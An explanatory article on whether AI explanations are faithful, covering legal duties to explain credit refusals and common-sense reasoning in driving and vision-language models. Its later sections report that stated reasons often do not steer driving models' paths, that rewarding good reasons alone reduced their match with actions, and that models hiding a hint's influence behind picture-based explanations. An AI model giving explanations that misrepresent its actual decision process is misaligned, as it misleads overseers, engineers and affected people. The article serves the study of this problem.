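The court tied the duty to explain to people's right to contest an automated decision, which they can't use properly if they don't know the reasons. A printout of the 3,000 comparisons behind the homeowner's refusal would not meet this standard, but a counterfactual explanation such as "we would have approved you with debts of $30,000" might. The ruling therefore doesn't favour readable models as such. A short scorecard makes the duty easy to meet, but a bank with 100 risk curves would have to summarise them, much as it would a black box.

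The word "actually" creates a risk for lenders that rely on post-hoc explanations. If the explanation is unfaithful, the lender may send reasons that are easy to understand but don't describe the procedure it applied. Such reasons would be hard to defend under this ruling, though the court did not discuss particular explanation methods or how faithful they must be.

### What applies in December 2026

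US lenders have had a duty to explain refusals for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the regulation's official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The homeowner's notice could list "amount of debt" without mentioning that $10,000 less would have been enough.

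In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons for denying credit. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects in May 2025. Withdrawing guidance does not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

The EU added a second right on 20 November 2026, when the provisions of the new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Under Article 18(8), consumers can ask for a clear explanation of any credit check that involves automated processing, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view, request a review and ask for a person to step in. The right applies whenever automated processing is involved, so a lender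 can't avoid the duty by having an officer approve each result. The directive does not cover loans secured on a home, so if the homeowner lived in the EU, she could use this right for an ordinary personal loan but not for her line of credit.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides a third right. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that evaluate creditworthiness or select job applicants. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. They can ask even when a person makes the final decision, according to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The right covers cases that other EU laws leave out and doesn't replace the rights those laws give.

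The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act. It postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. But those duties are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the act's general starting date did not change.

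A company could still dispute this by arguing that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 covers nothing until then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes that date as applying to systems classified as high-risk under Article 6, which is in Chapter III. However, Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of high-risk uses, and lawmakers could have postponed the article by name. Until a court rules, a person refused a loan in the EU can more safely rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

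| Law | Decisions it covers | What a person can ask for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, with or without a model | The specific main reasons | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including scores on which lenders draw strongly | The procedure and principles applied to their data | In force |
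| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit checks that involve automated processing, except for loans secured on a home | An explanation, a person's involvement and a review | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Appears to apply since 2 August 2026, but open to dispute |

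### Do technical explanations meet these duties?

Several papers from 2026, three of them summarised by SmarterArticles, argue that the usual explanation methods don't give people what these laws promise. A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. The Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argue that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular methods can't show whether a decision about a person was wrong.

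The mathematical objection is strong for feature attributions, which list each input's share of the result. The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, but the theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a list doesn't reliably reveal this. Sudjianto and Burakov also found that the main reason for a refusal can change with the comparison group.

The objection is weaker for counterfactual explanations, since the bank can run the model on the altered file and confirm the result. The objection also depends on what "wrong" means. If the file lists a debt that the homeowner has already repaid, a simple list of reasons may help her find the mistake. The CJEU treats checking the data as a separate right, under which she can see what the company holds about her. Comparing her file with the reasons may be enough to correct this kind of error, even if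 the reasons reveal little about the model.

If an applicant's file is correct but the model overestimates the risk of people like her, an explanation of her own case is unlikely to reveal the error. Finding that kind of error in Amsterdam required counting how many people in each group were wrongly flagged. An applicant can't do this, but a data protection authority can demand the information it needs from the company.

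## Multimodal systems that combine common-sense reasoning with explanation

A refusal notice can tell the homeowner that her debts counted against her without explaining why debts lead to default. She hardly needs the explanation, because most people know that money used to repay one lender can't also repay another. Common-sense knowledge consists of such facts about how things and people usually behave, which people seldom state because they assume others know them. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes because a child may run after it.

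Supporters expect common-sense knowledge to improve both accuracy and explanation. If a car's computer registers a ball only as a small round object, it has no reason to brake, but if it also links balls with children, it can brake in time and give that link as its reason. Most research on this approach concerns multimodal systems, which take in more than one kind of data, such as camera images, text and laser measurements.

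Mahmud, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision*, survey attempts to add such knowledge to image models. An ordinary vision network may detect a pedestrian at a crossing, they write, but not infer from her posture and gaze that she is about to step out. They express the remedy as a formula, in which X is the image, K is background knowledge and Y is the outcome to predict:

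P(Y | X, K) = P(Y | X) × P(Y | K)

This conveys the idea but isn't a valid rule of probability, because it counts how common the outcome is twice. A correct version for a single clue uses odds:

odds with the clue = odds without it × (chance of the clue if Y is true / chance of the clue if Y is false)

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a parked van, and there is a 2% chance (odds of 2 to 98) that a child is about to run out from behind it. The car then detects a rolling ball. If a rolling ball is 30 times as likely when there is a child as when there isn't one, the odds become 60 to 98, or a 38% chance. The car should now brake, and the rise from 2% to 38% explains why.

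Common-sense reasoning favours typical cases. Mahmud and colleagues show a horse with zebra-like stripes on its face, which a model could recognise as a horse because it is on a ranch with other horses. A real zebra on that ranch would be harder to recognise for the same reason. Common sense may therefore raise a self-driving car's average accuracy but still cause errors in unusual situations, which are often the dangerous ones.

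### Learning from people's reasons

One approach is to train models on people's written explanations. Rajani and colleagues tried this with text alone in *Explain Yourself!* (2019). They collected people's explanations for the answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions in a dataset called CoS-E, then trained a language model to write similar explanations for new questions. A second model was given each question with the generated explanation and chose an answer. Its accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than the best earlier result.

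Here, the reason is an input to the decision, like a chain of thought. But the second model might pick an option only because the reason contains a related word, so the gain doesn't prove that the model follows the argument.

Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a benchmark that Zellers and colleagues published in the same year, adds pictures. The model sees a still from a film and picks one of four answers to a question about it, such as why one person is pointing at another. It then picks one of four reasons. It scores only if both choices are right, so guessing succeeds one time in 16. The developers' model chose the right answer about 65% of the time and the right reason about 67% of the time, but got both right only about 44% of the time.

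Under joint scoring, a model gets no credit for a lucky answer with a bad reason. However, the test gives the model the correct answer before it chooses a reason, so a high score shows that the model can match reasons to answers, but not that its reason led it to its own answer.

### Checking a black box against stored facts

A carmaker could instead leave its black box unchanged and check the outputs against common-sense facts. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) presents such a checker, called a reasonableness monitor. It accepts a report that a person is crossing the street but rejects a report that a street light is crossing, because heavy inanimate objects don't move by themselves. Each part of the machine has its own monitor, and a program called the explanation synthesizer resolves conflicts between them.

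In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin applies the design to the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The accident data were not public, so she recreated the scene in a driving simulator. About six seconds before impact, the system works as follows:

1. It turns each part's data into a short description. The vision system's label for the pedestrian keeps switching between vehicle, bike and unknown object. The lidar, which measures distances with pulses of infrared light, has detected a large moving object. The tactics system, which controls the brakes and steering, reports that the car has been travelling fast and straight for ten seconds.
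2. The monitors check each description. They reject the vision report, because the stored facts contain nothing that links a vehicle, a bike and an unknown object except that they can be in the same place. They accept the other two reports.
3. The synthesizer compares the accepted reports with a ranked list of goals, which starts with passenger safety and ends with efficiency. Its safety rule treats an object as a threat if it is moving, near the car and large. The lidar's object meets all three conditions.
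4. The synthesizer trusts the lidar, discounts the vision system, and recommends slowing down and veering, because the car is going too fast to stop suddenly.

The explanation is faithful to the synthesizer, since it lists the rules and facts that the program applied. An engineer can also query the argument, for instance by asking whether the recommendation would change if the object were small. But the vision network remains as opaque as before, because the explanation doesn't show why it kept changing its labels.

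Because the safety rule is readable, its gaps are easy to find. A stationary lorry in the lane doesn't count as a threat under this rule because it isn't moving. A ball doesn't count either because it isn't large, so the system would need another rule to brake for a child chasing it. Gilpin wrote the rules by hand, and a real car would need a great many.

Gilpin's simulation shows that the rules can produce a sensible decision in a crash whose outcome she already knew. She ran it three times to check that the results were consistent, but those runs can't show how often the monitors would reject correct reports in ordinary traffic. A monitor that checked ten reports a second and wrongly rejected one in 10,000 would raise three or four false alarms an hour. That could be a serious drawback, since Gilpin notes that many manufacturers already ignore low-confidence detections to stop cars from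 constantly braking and starting again.

### Knowledge graphs and the move away from them

Checkers like Gilpin's usually get their facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements that connect two things, such as "cup – usually sits on – table". ConceptNet and ATOMIC are well-known examples, and *MMCOMET* (2026) links common-sense knowledge to images.

Mahmud and colleagues describe the usual design in four stages: a neural network turns the image into numbers, and the system then retrieves relevant facts, combines them with the image and draws a conclusion. If the network detects a cup floating in mid-air, the retrieved fact that cups usually sit on surfaces such as tables suggests that it has made a mistake. People can read the retrieved facts and delete any that are false, but they can't assume that the model used all of them, because the stage that combines them with the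 image is often a neural network too.

The system also can't retrieve a fact that nobody has entered in the graph, such as that children chase balls. Large models avoid this problem by learning common-sense knowledge from enormous amounts of text and images. According to Mahmud and colleagues, researchers relied on fixed graphs before 2019, on retrieval from outside sources until about 2021, and since then mostly on knowledge that models learn in training.

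The pursuit of accuracy led to this change, which made the models more capable but harder to inspect, because nobody can look up a single fact among billions of parameters. Using a separate program to check a large model's conclusions against a graph might make the system somewhat easier to inspect, and Mahmud and colleagues see such combinations as a likely next step.

### Cars that write their reasons

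NVIDIA has taken the idea furthest in driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces movements. One main part is a large network that reads the last two seconds of video and the car's recent motion, then writes a short reason, for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers. The other main part computes acceleration and steering for about the next six seconds. It receives the first network's internal numbers for both the written reason and the images, so it could plan a path from the images alone.

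The reasons used for training come from recordings of human drivers. Annotators first watch only the two seconds before a decision and list what might matter. They then watch the next six seconds, choose from 15 kinds of decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, and write a reason that uses only items on their list. This order stops them from citing events that happened after the decision. Language models such as GPT-5 follow a similar procedure to label recordings in bulk. The full dataset has 700,000 video segments.

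The reasons given for the driver's actions are an annotator's guesses, because the driver never gave any. A model that imitates these guesses perfectly has learned to explain driving as an annotator would, which isn't the same as reporting its own computation.

Writing reasons did go with better predictions. On difficult recordings, *Alpamayo-R1* compares three versions of a small model by how far their predicted paths were from the path the human driver took:

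| What the model learned to produce | Average distance from the real path |
|---|---|
| A path | 0.994 m |
| Short action labels and a path | 0.928 m |
| Reasons and a path | 0.868 m |

The third version's error was about 12% lower than the first's. The version trained on labels such as "steer left", which contain no explanation, achieved roughly half of that improvement. The error measure is also lenient, because each model made six predictions and only the closest one counted.

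Accounts of the simulation results conflict. The October 2025 text of the paper reports that, in 75 simulated scenarios, the reasoning model left the drivable area 11% of the time, against 17% for a model without reasoning, while close encounters with other road users fell only from 4% to 3%. The news article *Training Cars to Reason* instead gives 11% and 17% as the rates of close encounters. The paper's abstract, which Wang and colleagues revised in January 2026, also reports a 35% cut in close encounters, which matches a fall from 17% to 11%. The later version may correct a label or report new runs. In both accounts, the larger improvement amounts to four or five of the 75 scenarios, so the result is promising but imprecise.

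A final stage of training rewarded a small version of the model for giving good reasons, for choosing paths that matched those reasons, and for safety. Another AI model graded the reasons from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the reference text, and simple rules checked whether the paths matched the reasons.

| Rewards | Grade for reasons | Share of paths that match the reasons | Error of the likeliest path | Close encounters |
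|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Good reasons and matching paths | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Good reasons, matching paths and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded the model only for giving good reasons, its reasons improved but matched the car's path less often. A company that judged the model by its text alone would have thought it had become more explainable. Adding a reward for reasons that matched the path reversed this decline and also made the paths more accurate, which is the paper's best evidence that accuracy and explanation can improve together.

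NVIDIA has since enlarged the model and describes the new version, Alpamayo 2 Super, as having 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* adds that it uses cameras on all sides of the car and also outputs high-level decisions such as "yield". NVIDIA suggests using it as a teacher for smaller models that run in cars. If only the teacher writes reasons, those reasons would be a post-hoc explanation of what a different model did.

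### Do the reasons steer the car?

A model's text can match its planned path even if the model did not use the text to plan it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the text and the path agree, from mechanistic faithfulness, where the model uses the text to compute the path. If the text is "slow down for the red light" and the car slows down, both could come directly from the image of the light. Testing for mechanistic faithfulness requires changing the text. If "keep lane" is changed to "turn right", a mechanistically faithful model should plan a right turn.

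*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers kept the scene the same and inserted contradictory reasons calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical whenever the model had images of the road or a record of the car's recent motion. For Alpamayo-1.5, a successor of Alpamayo-R1, the inserted text had no measurable effect even when it had neither. Another driving model, OpenREAD, responded slightly once the researchers hid the images.

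Text that doesn't affect the car's path can't be the reason for that path. Ignoring inserted text is still partly a good thing, since a car would be dangerous if an inserted sentence could make it speed towards a red light. The inserted text may also be unlike anything the model would write itself.

A second test avoids the objection about inserted text by using the reasons the models wrote. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares the direction given in the text with where the planned path ends. Alpamayo-1.5's path went in the stated direction in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than a coin toss. Its "left" and "right" paths typically ended one centimetre apart, compared with about seven metres for another model, AutoVLA. A language model read the direction from the text and may have made mistakes, but the large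 gap for AutoVLA suggests that the method can detect a link between text and path when there is one.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 85% match in the earlier paper. The older figure comes from a different model and rules that also compare speed, and a text about keeping to the lane is easy to match on a straight road. The design may also contribute, because training teaches the large network to write paths as a series of symbols, which the final rewards can adjust directly, but in use the separate second part computes the path. The rewards could therefore strengthen the link between text and symbols more than the link between text and steering.

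Training a driving system to give reasons can improve its driving even if those reasons don't affect its decisions. Learning to write about barriers and pedestrians may help the network detect them, and the second part of the system can use that information without using the text. In that case the accuracy gain is real, but it doesn't show that the explanations reflect how the system makes decisions. AutoVLA's result shows that text and driving can be more closely linked, although agreement between them alone doesn't prove that the text causes the system's choice of path.

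### Models that answer questions about pictures

Models that only answer questions show similar problems. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 18 vision-language models. To see when each model settled on an answer, they cut its chain of thought short at different points and measured how likely it was to give each option. Models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and the remaining steps mostly reinforced it.

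They also measured whether reasoning corrects mistakes:

net gain = share of wrong first answers that reasoning corrects − share of right first answers that it spoils

If reasoning corrects 40% of the wrong answers and makes 10% of the right ones wrong, the net gain is 0.3. Models trained specifically for reasoning gained more than others. For one family of these models, Qwen3-VL, the gain was largest when the question was mainly text and shrank as more of the information was presented in the image. Early commitment to an answer suggests that much of the explanation's text adds little to the decision, though the explanation can still be true.

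In another test, the researchers put the whole problem in the picture and added a misleading hint in text. The hints consistently influenced the models. Models trained to reason were more likely to mention the hint, but their long explanations could make an answer that came from the hint seem to be based on the picture. The other models mentioned hints less openly, though their shorter explanations made conflicts with the picture easier to see.

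*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of photographs that differed in small ways, such as a missing object or a changed colour. One test asked each model two separate questions, whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different, and counted contradictory answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones. The paper concludes that models, especially proprietary ones, become less consistent as differences get harder to see.

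Their own figures support this only for some models. Seven of the 12 gave contradictory answers less often on hard pairs than on easy ones. A model that misses every difference can answer "same" every time, so a low contradiction rate doesn't show that it compared the pairs carefully.

More worryingly, GLM-4.5V detected a change in 92.5% of the pairs with several differences, but its explanations scored only 58.3% for agreement with the pictures. The researchers also found cases where a model attended to the right part of the image but described it wrongly. Like the comparison of heatmaps with radiologists' markings, their score measures whether an explanation fits the picture, not whether it is faithful to the model.

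These two studies used diagrams, science questions and edited photographs, so their rates don't apply to medicine, where the same weakness could do more harm. A chest X-ray often comes with a note about what the referring doctor suspects. A hospital could test whether a system relies on the note by keeping the X-ray the same, changing the suspected disease, and checking whether the diagnosis changes while the explanation still refers only to the lungs.

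### Cost and disagreement

A self-driving car may not have time to write out its reasoning before it acts. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that each decision takes 99 milliseconds with reasoning and 29 without, and nearly all of the difference is spent generating about 40 tokens of text. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels roughly a metre in those extra 70 milliseconds. On a powerful processor, the model only just meets the usual 100-millisecond limit. The paper proposes that later versions write reasons only in dangerous or ambiguous situations, which would save time but require the model to recognise such situations before reasoning about them.

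If the written reasons don't affect how the car drives, a manufacturer could train the model with them but not have it generate them on the road. Comparing the same trained model with and without its written reasons would show whether taking the extra 70 milliseconds to generate them improves accuracy.

Another objection is that people share less common sense than the term suggests. In *A Framework for Quantifying Individual and Collective Common Sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) had 2,046 people rate 4,407 claims and found that only a small share of people agreed on more than a small share of the claims. A system that treats one group's assumptions as universal may therefore give explanations that seem wrong to people outside that group.

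The claims people most readily accept as common sense are facts about the everyday physical world, such as that lorries are heavy, and these are mostly the facts a self-driving car needs. People find it harder to agree on causes, and Wang and colleagues doubt that complete agreement about why a driver acted is a meaningful target. They broke the question into true-or-false parts, such as whether the text names the right decision, and GPT-5's answers matched people's 92% of the time.

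The reply works less well for a bank. The belief that people who move house often are unreliable, which many people would call common sense, is a guess about a group and may be false of the applicant. An auditor could spot this belief in a readable list, just as they could spot a rule that uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, but might miss it in a large model.

### From simulation to the road

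The 75 scenarios in the NVIDIA simulation last 20 seconds each, for a total of 25 minutes of distinct driving. The company chose them for their difficulty, so they can't show how often the car would fail on an ordinary journey. In the simulator, other cars and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the model does, whereas a real driver might brake to let the car in, and a real pedestrian might hesitate and then step out. The analysis left out incidents in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become unreliable there.

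Newer tools such as NVIDIA's AlpaGym address part of this by simulating road users that react to the car. Wang and colleagues' test car also drove through city streets without human intervention, which shows that the model runs fast enough for real traffic. Estimating how often the model makes rare, serious mistakes would take far more driving.

None of these driving tests measured whether the written reasons help anyone. *Training Cars to Reason* suggests that engineers could read them after an accident to learn why the car acted as it did and correct its training. But if a model's path follows its stated direction only as often as a coin toss would, the engineers could spend months correcting a mistake that appeared in the text but did not contribute to the crash.
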